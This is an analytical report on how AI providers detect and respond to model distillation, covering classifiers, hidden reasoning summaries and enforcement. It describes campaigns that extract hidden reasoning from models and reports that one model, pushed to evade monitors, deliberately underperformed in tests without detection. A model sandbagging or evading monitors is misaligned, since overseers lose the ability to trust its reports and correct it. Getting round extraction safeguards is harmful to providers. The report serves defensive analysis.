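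Few accounts in a distributed campaign would fill a window of 1,500 requests quickly. At six requests a day, an account in the Moonshot relay would need more than eight months. If the provider had already linked the accounts, the whole relay, which sent about 30,000 requests a day, would fill a window in little over an hour. Even then, the detector might find nothing, because Moonshot's real customers had written the questions.

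The researchers also tested the effect of uncaught attacks contaminating the reference set. With 1 percent contamination, detection of the 5 percent mixtures roughly halved, to 31.0 percent. With 5 percent contamination, the reference set looked like the mixtures rather than honest traffic, so the detector caught almost none of the mixtures and flagged 62.7 percent of honest windows. A provider would therefore need a reference set from customers it has good reason to trust.

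The false-positive rate would probably be higher than 0.3 percent for real customers, because the honest windows were random samples from the same pool as the reference and so resembled it. A customer who uses the model only to translate German contracts would send traffic very different from the provider's average without distilling anything. The attacks were also academic, built from sources such as Wikipedia text and medical questions, and may differ from commercial campaigns.

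### Hiding among ordinary prompts

A distiller who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like legitimate ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When attack queries made up 5 percent of the window, one version reduced detection from 84 to 70 percent, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76 to 67 percent. Once attack queries made up 10 percent of the window, the disguise did not help.

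Khilar reports a similar trade-off from earlier work on mathematics. A small student model trained on 3,000 questions and answers improved its score on a test of school mathematics by 10.4 percentage points when the questions came straight from a public dataset, and by 7.6 when real users' prompts made up half of the campaign. The gain was 4.4 points when a model rewrote the problems in users' voices. The campaign that was hardest to detect used only real users' prompts, chosen to favour useful topics, and gained 2.2 points. Both experiments suggest that concealing a campaign weakens the student. However, they used small models and narrow tasks, and a company with millions of real customers already receives varied and useful prompts from them.

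Content classifiers may therefore find only part of a campaign. In the same earlier work, a content test flagged between 12 and 31 percent of the accounts that were working together, and at least 94 percent of the accounts it flagged did belong to a campaign. Khilar proposes finding the rest by comparing the timing of their requests with that of the flagged accounts. If one program hands out work to many accounts, a new request on one account tends to follow the end of an answer on another. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, this method ranked the remaining ones above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. The result covered several ways of distributing the work, in traffic that included thousands of real accounts.

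The timing method is better for extending a case than for starting one. In the real traffic, Khilar's detectors left "at least 96%" of random groups of accounts unflagged, but a false-alarm rate of up to 4 percent would be far too high for a search of millions of accounts. The method also can't distinguish a campaign from an ordinary company that shares work among its own accounts, because timing shows that the accounts share software but not what the software is for.

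### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier flags many honest accounts when distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them used for extraction, and its classifier flags 90 percent of these and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so only about 18 percent of its flags would be right.

Clusters can improve this considerably. For simplicity, suppose the provider sorts all its accounts into clusters of 100 and acts only when the classifier flags at least ten accounts in one cluster. The classifier flags about 90 accounts in an extraction cluster and about one in an honest cluster. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest cluster reaches ten flags is less than one in ten million. The provider finds all 250 extraction clusters, including the 2,500 accounts the classifier missed,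 and almost certainly accuses nobody else.

In reality the errors are often related. If 100 employees at one firm use the same program to grade chatbot answers, the classifier will probably flag nearly all of them or nearly none. Suppose 200 honest clusters are firms like this and the classifier flags every employee. These firms account for 20,000 of the 99,750 false flags, and the provider accuses 200 honest clusters along with the 250 guilty ones. If all the false flags came from such firms, the provider would accuse about 998 honest clusters.

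| What the provider flags | Extracting | Honest | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, 1% false positives | 22,500 | 99,750 | 18% |
| Accounts, 0.1% false positives | 22,500 | 9,975 | 69% |
| Clusters, independent errors | 250 | almost none | nearly 100% |
| Clusters, 200 firms with a shared workload | 250 | 200 | 56% |
| Clusters, all false flags from such firms | 250 | about 998 | 20% |

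Correlated errors can also hide a distiller. If the classifier does not recognise one operator's style, it will miss most of that operator's accounts, and counting flags across those accounts will not help.

Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but reports of its October post connect the figure with different things. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* applies it to the safety system in general, The Tribune to the two-stage classifier and Khilar to account bans. As a rate per account, it would produce up to about 10,000 wrongful flags in the example, and 69 percent of flags would be right. As a rate per request, it would mean something else for heavy users. A programmer whose coding agent sends 1,000 requests would have a chance of

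1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't. Most customers would never have a request blocked, while a few whose work resembles extraction would have it happen constantly. An average rate, however low, does not reveal how badly the classifier treats those few. KultureGeek notes that the October results come from Anthropic's own measurements and that no independent audit has confirmed them.

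### Legitimate work that looks like extraction

Benchmarking is perhaps the legitimate use that most resembles distillation. A researcher comparing models sends thousands of test questions with identical instructions, asks each question once and often starts on the day a new model comes out. A distiller may do the same. The provider can check whether the questions come from a known public test, but distillers use public datasets too, and a company's private test looks like an unfamiliar list of tasks. Total volume is more informative, since an evaluation normally ends after a few thousand questions.

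Software companies also generate synthetic data for innocent reasons, such as making up customer records to test a new database. They send many repetitive requests, and a program stores the answers. The same is true when a company uses a model to grade its own chatbot. Coding agents also make heavy, repetitive use of a model, and coding is a subject that several of the accused companies targeted.

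A project's legitimacy can depend on the provider's terms as well as the customer's behaviour. In *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says Anthropic restricted his paid account for training a competitor. By his account, an openly published model generated his training examples, while Claude only submitted the jobs and analysed the results. He says Anthropic's system moved him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on fine-tuning.

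If his description is accurate, a distillation classifier made a mistake, because the training examples did not come from Claude. But Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to develop competing models, whoever supplies the data, and the company may have been enforcing that rule. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared, so nobody outside the company can say which activity caused the restrictions.

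Customers can contest a mistake only if they notice it. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, it said that its interventions against distillation attempts would be visible to users (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it planned to limit some other uses of the model without telling them.

### The privacy cost of reading prompts

The provider's software has to read every customer's requests to judge their content, and those requests may include medical questions, unpublished research or a company's source code. Most customers will never know their score. The intrusion is greater when an employee reviews the flagged accounts. If reviewers read 20 exchanges from each of the 122,250 accounts in the base-rate example, they read about 2.4 million exchanges, about 2 million of them from honest customers.

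To detect slow campaigns, a provider must also store data about past requests. If it deletes prompts after a day, it cannot compare this month's requests with last month's. It could keep only embeddings or a code for each template, but embeddings can still reveal what a text was about. Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' prompts with model providers, so it would have to run the classifier itself or pass only a score to the provider.

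A provider can limit how much user text people read by checking usage signals and timing first, and opening the text only when a whole cluster looks suspicious. This protects honest individuals better than honest companies, whose shared accounts look suspicious by these measures. Timing can also reveal private information. Khilar cites research in which eavesdroppers inferred the content of encrypted AI conversations from the length and timing of the tokens.

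## Showing summaries in place of the model's reasoning

An extraction classifier will probably miss an operator who relays real customers' questions and keeps every answer. The provider can make those answers less useful for training by leaving out the reasoning that produced them. Because the provider does this for every customer, the operator can't get the reasoning by spreading requests over more accounts.

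### From trace to summary

A model may try several approaches and correct mistakes in its reasoning trace before it writes its answer. A second process summarises the trace, and the customer receives the summary with the answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The task was to find the number k that makes the vector ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The customer sees a paragraph listing the steps, then a short calculation that ends in k = −1/3, but not anything the model tried and abandoned.

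Some of GPT-5.4 mini's responses in the tests had an empty summary. The other summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden trace was typically about four times as long as the summary.

The model may need its reasoning again later. Suppose a customer's coding agent asks for help with a faulty program. The model reasons for 3,000 tokens, picks the likeliest of four causes and asks the agent to run a test. The agent runs it on the customer's computer and sends back the result in a new request. Without the trace, the model would have to work out the causes again, at the customer's expense. The provider therefore sends the trace to the customer's software as an encrypted reasoning block, which the software returns with each later request. According to Tom's Hardware, this saves the provider from storing the trace.

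A provider could instead keep the traces on its own servers, so nobody outside would hold even an unreadable copy. But traces often repeat parts of the customer's code or documents, and some businesses do not allow a provider to store such material.

Encryption prevents the customer from reading the block, but the provider must decrypt it before the model can use it. After that, the trace stays secret only if the model does not repeat it.

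### How summaries became normal

When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed ChatGPT users a summary instead. The reasons it gave included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour. Traces are most useful for monitoring if the company has not trained the model to make them presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers the unpolished text. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and said it had tried to compensate by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

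Anthropic was initially more open and displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in February 2025, but it switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May. Google introduced summaries for Gemini 2.5 in the same month. Zhang and colleagues cite all three companies' documentation and say that commercial services typically reveal a final answer with a short summary. OpenAI apparently considers even the summaries worth protecting, since they are among the features it restricts to verified organisations. DeepSeek, by contrast, shows the full reasoning traces of its open model R1.

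### What a student loses without the trace

The OpenAI experiment that compared exact traces with what customers normally see had the teacher do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Students trained on exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, they led only at the largest tested inference budget (the amount of computation a model may spend on a problem) and fell behind at smaller ones, according to OKDiario. Asianet Newsable says the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", which could mean more than one. Neither outlet gives the scores, so the size of the lead is unknown.

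The length of the reasoning might explain this result. A student trained on long traces learns to reason at length. If it needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem but is limited to 5,000, it fails where a student that reasons more briefly might succeed. Reinforcement learning may also have helped the student trained on summaries find methods that the summaries left out.

A summary therefore seems to protect best against a developer who only fine-tunes, and probably less well against one who can afford a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards, as the large Chinese laboratories can. The remaining advantage may still matter, because an attacker with a valuable target would choose the largest budget available. OpenAI concludes only that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The comparison does not measure how much the summary-trained student learned from its teacher,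 which may have been a great deal. Measuring that would require a third student trained without a teacher.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran an independent test that included untrained students. They used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because its visible traces let them compare real reasoning with summaries. The students were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned them on different parts of R1's output on 10,000 questions from a public collection, then tested them on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on a mixture of physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

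| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Answers and invented reasoning | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

After training on answers with summaries, Llama improved by a few points at most, and Qwen got worse. The researchers suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for MATH500, so training it on new text could lower its score. Students trained on real traces scored 5.6 to 19.7 points higher than those trained on answers with summaries. On a programming benchmark, though, Llama's score fell from 13.1 to 9.8 percent after training on real traces, while Qwen's rose from 28.9 to 33.2 percent.

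The fourth row weakens the case for summaries. For these students, a separate model invented reasoning to fit R1's visible answers and summaries. This reasoning closed much of the gap without having to match R1's real trace. When the separate model had only the answers to work from, Qwen's score on JEEBench fell from 36.3 to 29.7 percent, and Llama's fell from 24.2 to 16.3 percent. A summary that is nearly useless as training text can therefore still help a distiller indirectly. A provider that showed only answers would reveal less, but its customers would have nothing to help them follow the model's work.

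The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. Qwen's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2 to 68.4 percent after training on answers alone, and to 19.8 percent after training on answers and summaries. The larger drop probably has more to do with the format of the text than with the missing reasoning, so it may overstate how well hiding the traces protects a model. Training on R1's answers, with summaries of similar length and style, had left the same Qwen model at 63.0 percent.

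Invented reasoning raised Qwen to 76.0 percent on MATH500 and 43.7 percent on JEEBench, but students trained on R1's freely available traces did about as well. With R1's traces, Qwen also reached 43.7 percent on JEEBench, and Llama scored higher on both tests than it did with invented reasoning. A distiller with access to R1 therefore had little to gain in this experiment from GPT-5.4 mini, which was only about as capable as R1. The researchers expect invented reasoning to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model whose traces the distiller can read, which is the situation that worries providers of the strongest models. The experiment supports this only indirectly. When the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker open model, Qwen scored 31.6 percent on JEEBench with invented reasoning and 19.7 percent with the weak model's own traces.

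Hiding the trace also does little against a distiller who uses the teacher as a grader, because a score alone is enough for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum also describes requests for more detail, such as the criteria behind a grade and the weight of each factor, which a teacher that explains its grades includes in the visible answer. The provider could forbid such explanations, but then a company that uses the model to check its own chatbot could not find out why an answer scored badly.

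### Attempts to obtain the hidden text

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a set of more than 100,000 prompts as an attempt to force Gemini to output its full reasoning, though the one instruction it quotes only sets the language of that reasoning. A developer building an application for Korean users might give the same instruction to get Gemini's summaries in Korean. Google infers that this was an attack from the breadth of the questions, which is reasonable but not conclusive. It says that its systems "lowered the risk of this particular attack" and protected the reasoning traces, but doesn't say whether any responses contained hidden reasoning.

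The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI began with a small number of requests on July 1 and peaked with the 16,000 requests of July 24 and 25. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28. Reports differ on why the count of users rose from just over 4,000 to more than 15,000. The Tribune attributes the increase to further investigation, which would mean that the first count missed most of the users. CyberScoop writes that the number had climbed to 15,000 by July 28, which would suggest that the campaign was still growing. OpenAI linked only part of the activity to Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it would not share more "for security reasons".

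All these figures count attempts, which OpenAI called "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI gave neither a success rate nor the names of the models. If all 16,000 requests had each produced a 2,500-token trace, the operators would have collected 40 million tokens in two days, and more examples than the Cornell researchers used to train their student models. With a 1% success rate, they would have had 160 traces, too few to be of much use.

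Withheld reasoning can still leak. Independent researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk recovered it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through the ordinary interface, without breaking the encryption. Anthropic says that Moonshot did the same with Claude. The researchers could not repeat the attacks after the companies changed their interfaces. According to The Indian Express, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations", which suggests that more lasting fixes were still to come.

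The researchers also warned that someone could use the weakness to retrieve passwords and API keys. If a coding agent opens a file containing a password, the model may copy the password into its trace, which the customer's software then stores inside the encrypted block. A developer who believes nobody can read the block may not protect it as carefully as the original file.

The same group looked for signs that hidden reasoning had reached other companies' models. For each of 90 questions, they gave several open models the first few words of a closed model's trace. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tended to continue much as the hidden traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling showed no such similarity to Claude Opus, which makes it less likely that any capable model would continue the text in the same way. But Kimi could have picked up the style from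 reasoning that Claude wrote out on request, or from text that other people had published. The researchers say the similarity "cannot causally establish distillation".

### Repairs and OpenAI's tests

The Tribune reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI strengthened the protection of hidden reasoning across users, workspaces, organisations and families of models. It also blocked a way for someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning to recover its contents. While the model is still sending its answer, a further check holds back text that might expose its reasoning.

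GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, go further by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, according to OKDiario. If a customer changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models, whose protections are weaker, can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

A common way to make such a tie is to compute a short fingerprint of the conversation so far and seal it with the trace. When the sealed block comes back, the provider recomputes the fingerprint from the accompanying messages. If even one word has changed, the fingerprints differ and the provider can reject the block. OpenAI may use a different technique.

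This protection can inconvenience honest customers. Suppose a coding agent has worked on a program for three hours. To save money, the agent's software replaces the first hour of the conversation with a short digest. That changes earlier messages, so the model may lose its reasoning from the next two hours and have to redo some of it. A customer who moves a conversation from GPT-6.2 Astra to an older, cheaper model also loses the reasoning.

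OpenAI tested these measures together with its refusal training and classifiers. It used six attacker models to generate automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Some attacks targeted reasoning from an earlier request, and others targeted the reasoning behind the current request.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
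| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

In these tests, about one in two attacks on earlier reasoning succeeded before the changes, and one in 500 after them. For attacks on current reasoning, the success rate fell from about one in four to one in 111. Tying reasoning to its conversation probably helps less with current reasoning, because the model is legitimately using that reasoning during the attack, so the provider has to rely on the model's refusal and on the classifiers.

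If the rates applied to single requests and each attempt were independent, 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning would yield 8,640 traces from the old system and 32 from the new one. But real attempts are not independent, because an operator who found a working method would reuse it until OpenAI noticed. An average success rate of 0.2 percent could mean that every method almost always fails or, much worse, that one rare method works reliably.

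The comparison also changes the model and its safeguards together, so it cannot show which fix helped most. That matters to customers who still use GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI says it is bringing some of the improvements to that model. The results come from OpenAI's tests of its own product, but they are still useful evidence because the company published a high failure rate for the safeguards it had relied on until then.

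Some ways to extract the reasoning remained open in September. OpenAI said it still had to give models hosted by its partners the same protection as its own products, and that attacks through tool output needed additional checks. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also said other companies' models had the same weakness. Even perfect protection of the original trace would not stop a distiller from asking the model for a new explanation, as DeepSeek did with Claude, or from training on invented reasoning.

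### What hidden reasoning costs customers and researchers

When developers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, they lose a way to find mistakes. For example, a program that uses a model to approve refunds might pay a customer €900 instead of €90. The full trace might show that the model misread a decimal comma in the invoice, which the developer could fix by changing the number format. A summary might show only that the model checked the invoice and calculated the refund. The developer would then have to vary the invoice and repeat the request, paying for each attempt, until the cause became clear.

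Developers made this complaint when Google replaced the full traces in AI Studio, its tool for building with Gemini, with summaries in May 2025. A Google product lead replied that the change did not affect the model's performance, but accepted that some uses required the traces and said the company could explore bringing them back for developers. Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 to contact its sales staff. Such an exception makes sense because the company can investigate a few applicants much more thoroughly than it can check everyone who signs up, but it helps a large business more than a student or a small firm, who may not get an answer from sales.

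Customers also pay for text they never see. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing, and they give GPT-5.4 mini's price as $4.50 per million output tokens. If an answer takes 300 tokens and its trace takes 2,500, the customer pays

2,800 × $4.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0126

and about 89 percent of that is for the trace. A business with a million such requests a month would spend $11,250 of its $12,600 on hidden text. The computation is real, and so is its benefit to the answer, so the charge is not unfair in itself. But the customer has to trust the provider's count, and cannot see whether the model spent 2,000 of the tokens going round in circles. Distillers pay for the hidden tokens too, though the expense will hardly deter them. The Cornell researchers collected 10,000 answers with summaries for $173.28.

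A summary can also be wrong. According to GPT-5.4 mini's summary for the vector problem, the model will "compute k as a + b". This makes no sense, because k is the unknown, and the answer correctly uses ka + b. The summarising process may have garbled the expression, or the model may have made the slip in its trace and corrected it later, but a customer who sees only the summary cannot tell which. The mistake is harmless here because the answer contains the full calculation. Such a mistake would matter more if a doctor or an auditor used the summary to decide whether to trust a conclusion.

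When summaries replace the model's reasoning, outside researchers lose evidence about how the model behaves. *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI monitors the model's full traces during internal use. It also says that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning a monitor reading the trace is less likely to notice misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

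Outsiders would need the full traces to check these findings. Summaries are a poor substitute, because a reader who finds no incriminating remark cannot know whether the model never wrote one or the summariser dropped it. A provider can give selected researchers access to full traces, but it then chooses who examines its product. Withholding the traces may matter somewhat less than it appears to, since OpenAI's own results suggest that even a full trace can conceal misbehaviour. Those results also give outsiders more reason to check for themselves.

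Some customers are better off with hidden traces. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens in the Cornell tests and often contained dead ends, and few people would want to read all that before every answer. Traces can also reveal private information. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually gives it confidential instructions. The model may repeat these instructions while it reasons, and the company's users could read them if the chatbot displayed full traces.

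## Responding to a suspected campaign

Once a classifier has flagged an account or a cluster of accounts, the provider must decide how to treat a customer who may be innocent. It can monitor the customer, restrict their use of the service, or close the accounts. More severe responses stop more extraction if the suspicion is right but do more harm if it is wrong. Most of them also reveal something about what the provider has noticed to whoever is running the accounts.

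| Response | Evidence it needs | What the operator learns | Harm to a customer wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One weak signal | Nothing | Staff may read private prompts |
| Slow down | A few signals, such as unusual volume | Little, if the limit looks ordinary | Work takes longer and coding agents stall |
| Demand verification | Moderate suspicion | Perhaps that the provider flagged the account | Lost time, personal data handed over, and lost access for people without the right papers |
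| Withhold features or strong models | Fairly strong suspicion | That the provider has restricted the account | Poorer results, though the customer can see why |
| Alter answers | Nearly as much as a ban | Nothing, until the operator tests the answers | Unreliable work, without any warning |
| Ban one account | Strong evidence about that account | Which account the provider caught | Loss of access and saved work |
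| Ban a cluster | Strong evidence of extraction and of a shared operator | How much of the network the provider has found | Colleagues or classmates lose access together |

### When a ban is worth it

Having milder options means that a provider should demand more evidence before it bans anyone. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a distiller, L the loss a response would prevent and F the harm it would do to an honest customer, the expected gain from the response is

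p × L − (1 − p) × F

Here are invented values for three of the responses, on a scale where a distiller's account does 100 units of damage if the provider takes no action.

| Response | L | F | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Best of the three if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | 1 | 3% | 3% to 9% |
| Demand verification | 70 | 5 | 7% | 9% to 91% |
| Ban | 100 | 300 | 75% | above 91% |

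When an account is 80 percent likely to be part of a campaign, requiring identity verification is better than banning it, and banning it is better than doing nothing. Verification prevents most of the loss and lets most honest customers keep their access. A provider that could only ban or ignore accounts would ban many more innocent people.

Asking a customer to verify their identity also produces evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example on identity checks, that 70 percent of distillers' accounts fail and 5 percent of honest customers fail or give up. If the provider thought an account was 10 percent likely to be a distiller's, a failure raises that probability to 61 percent and a pass lowers it to 3 percent. On these figures, a failed check is a reason to restrict the account but is far from enough to justify a ban.

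According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI combines machine learning with human review to identify customers who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Human review makes most sense before a ban, since reviewers can't check every account that a provider only slows down.

### What a response gives away

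Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, describes an unnamed laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory could see each refusal, so it knew which techniques to drop. It then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

A provider has to immediately block requests that would expose hidden reasoning, even if this helps reveal its detector. It has more freedom over when to act against the account. If it bans an account seconds after a request, the operator can guess what caused the ban, but if it bans 500 accounts together a week later, the operator has thousands of requests to consider and may draw the wrong conclusion.

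Restricting one model can also lead the operator to switch to another. When Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they did so expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Withholding a strong model still helps if the alternatives are less useful to the distiller, but that wasn't clearly the case here because one alternative was another company's best model.

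### Banning now or mapping the network first

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into a campaign from data generation to model launch. If Anthropic had banned the accounts immediately, it would probably have missed some of the evidence about who was behind them, such as the match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public plans.

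Anthropic does not say whether it delayed a ban on purpose, when it closed the accounts, or how many of MiniMax's more than 13 million exchanges took place after it noticed the campaign. If a quarter did, for example, MiniMax got over 3 million answers while Anthropic was watching. The case shows what a provider can learn by waiting, but not whether that knowledge justified letting MiniMax collect more answers.

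Waiting does the least harm when the provider knows only a small part of the network. Suppose a distiller sends 100,000 requests a day through a reseller's 1,000 accounts, each of which can send 200 a day. If the provider has found 300 of the accounts and bans them immediately, the other 700 can still send 140,000 requests a day, so the ban doesn't reduce the distiller's traffic.

Now suppose the provider waits, and each day of watching reveals a fifth of the accounts still hidden. After ten days, it has found all but about 75. Banning the accounts it has found cuts the network's capacity to 15,000 requests a day. If the reseller adds 50 accounts a day, the traffic takes about nine days to recover, and the ban prevents roughly 400,000 exchanges. The distiller got no more answers during the ten days of watching than it would have after an early ban, because the traffic would have continued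 either way.

The benefit of watching accounts before banning them depends heavily on how fast the reseller can replace them. Just Security writes that when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours. A reseller with 925 accounts in reserve would be back to full capacity the same day, and the provider would have gained little from waiting except knowledge of the network. Watching also stops being useful once the provider has found nearly all the accounts, since further delay only gives the reseller more answers.

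The urgency of a response also depends on what the operator is taking. A few more days of ordinary coding answers may do little harm, but a working method for extracting hidden reasoning is urgent. OpenAI disrupted the July 2026 campaign within days of its peak, according to The Tribune, and closed a route that could expose hidden reasoning. Closing a technical route works against every account that relies on it, including those the provider has not found, so the provider doesn't need to map the network of accounts first.

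Staff make decisions like these faster if they have practised them. eSecurity Planet recommends exercises that cover account abuse, extraction through proxies and when staff should pass a case to their superiors.

### Altering the answers

A provider could keep serving a suspected distiller but make the answers worse training data, instead of just watching or banning the account. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce what the distiller gains. Google says its defences can degrade a student model's performance. A provider need not give false answers to do this, since removing useful reasoning might have the same effect.

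Researchers have tried to alter a model's text without making the model less accurate. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher model samples the words of its reasoning. At the same teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered text did significantly worse on two sets of mathematics problems than students trained on ordinarily sampled text.

A talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that altering the teacher model's reasoning reduced the student's accuracy from 62 to about 45 percent when the teacher got 80 percent of the problems right. Most of the reasoning still looked sensible, but it contained strange fragments, such as computer codes in the middle of a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a distiller could get around the method by filtering the text.

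The student's 17-point loss would matter to a distiller, but a score of 45 percent is still usable for some purposes, and the test covered only mathematics. The fragments would also be a nuisance in a product that shows its reasoning to customers. Where customers see only a summary, the provider would have to alter the summary or the answer instead, and a mistake in the answer can do real damage.

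The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of their data and switch routes automatically, which weakens the agencies' recommendation. If a provider makes one answer in 20 wrong, a company that checks 1,000 answers against known solutions will find about 50 extra mistakes. It can then discard the data and switch to another route, much as it would after a ban. A smaller alteration is harder to detect but probably does less damage to the student model. Altering answers works best against careless distillers, whom the provider could often have caught by other means.

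Altered answers also reach people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate, a provider that altered the answers of every flagged account would give worse answers to 99,750 honest customers as well as to 22,500 distillers' accounts. Even a correctly flagged account may belong to a reseller whose other users are students and translators. In the Moonshot relay, the altered answers would have gone to Kimi's customers.

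A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal or switch providers, but a customer who receives subtly worse answers may unknowingly put faulty code into a product or publish a benchmark score that is too low. The provider would also be charging that customer for a model it was secretly degrading.

Secretly making answers less correct is therefore hard to justify unless the provider could already ban the cluster with confidence, and even then only briefly, for instance while it maps the rest of the network. Leaving out explanations that honest customers rarely need is safer. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which is a more defensible aim than the agencies' advice.

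### Enforcement on record

OpenAI says it detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns in 2026 and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Asianet Newsable reports that the pace rose considerably over the summer. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts, according to OKDiario.

Anthropic's February report covered about 24,000 accounts across three campaigns, and OpenAI may have acted against as many in each of its busiest weeks. But the range is wide. At 5,000 accounts a week, OpenAI would act against 260,000 in a year, and at 50,000 a week, against 2.6 million. The reported figures do not separate bans from milder restrictions or show how many accounts replaced ones that OpenAI had already closed, so they are a better measure of how much work OpenAI is doing than of how many distillers it faces.

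After the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls, widened its monitoring and changed its usage policy. The new policy took effect on November 20, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). It forbids customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's. It also expressly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Both rules cover people who act on someone else's behalf or train no model themselves. A service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now needs advance approval, but a company that builds the models into a feature of its own app does not.

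The approval rule makes enforcement simpler because OpenAI can close an unapproved reseller's account for reselling, without having to show that anyone trained a model on the answers, which is often impossible to tell from the traffic. The rule will also catch resellers with no distillers among their customers. Resale may be hard to distinguish from an app's own feature in a general chat app, whose main feature is access to somebody else's model.

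Enforcement may be uneven. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation through closed APIs as a standard industry technique that has always been a grey area. It says that Elon Musk's xAI has been distilling from OpenAI, citing Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A provider that tolerated this from an American competitor while banning Chinese ones would find it harder to claim that it was only enforcing its terms.

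### Sharing indicators

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shares "indicators of compromise", the security industry's term for traces, such as a network address or a domain, that help other companies recognise the same attacker. For distillation, useful indicators might also include a reseller's payment details or a distinctive prompt template. Neither company has published a list of what it shares in these cases.

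OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, to share information for detecting adversarial distillation, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. OpenAI passed its findings about the July campaign to the Forum and to government information-sharing channels, according to Tom's Hardware. Cloud platforms and aggregators matter as much as the Forum's members, because they often hold identity and payment data that the model's provider lacks. OpenAI advises other developers to agree common enforcement standards with their partners, so that an operator banned in one place does not continue in another.

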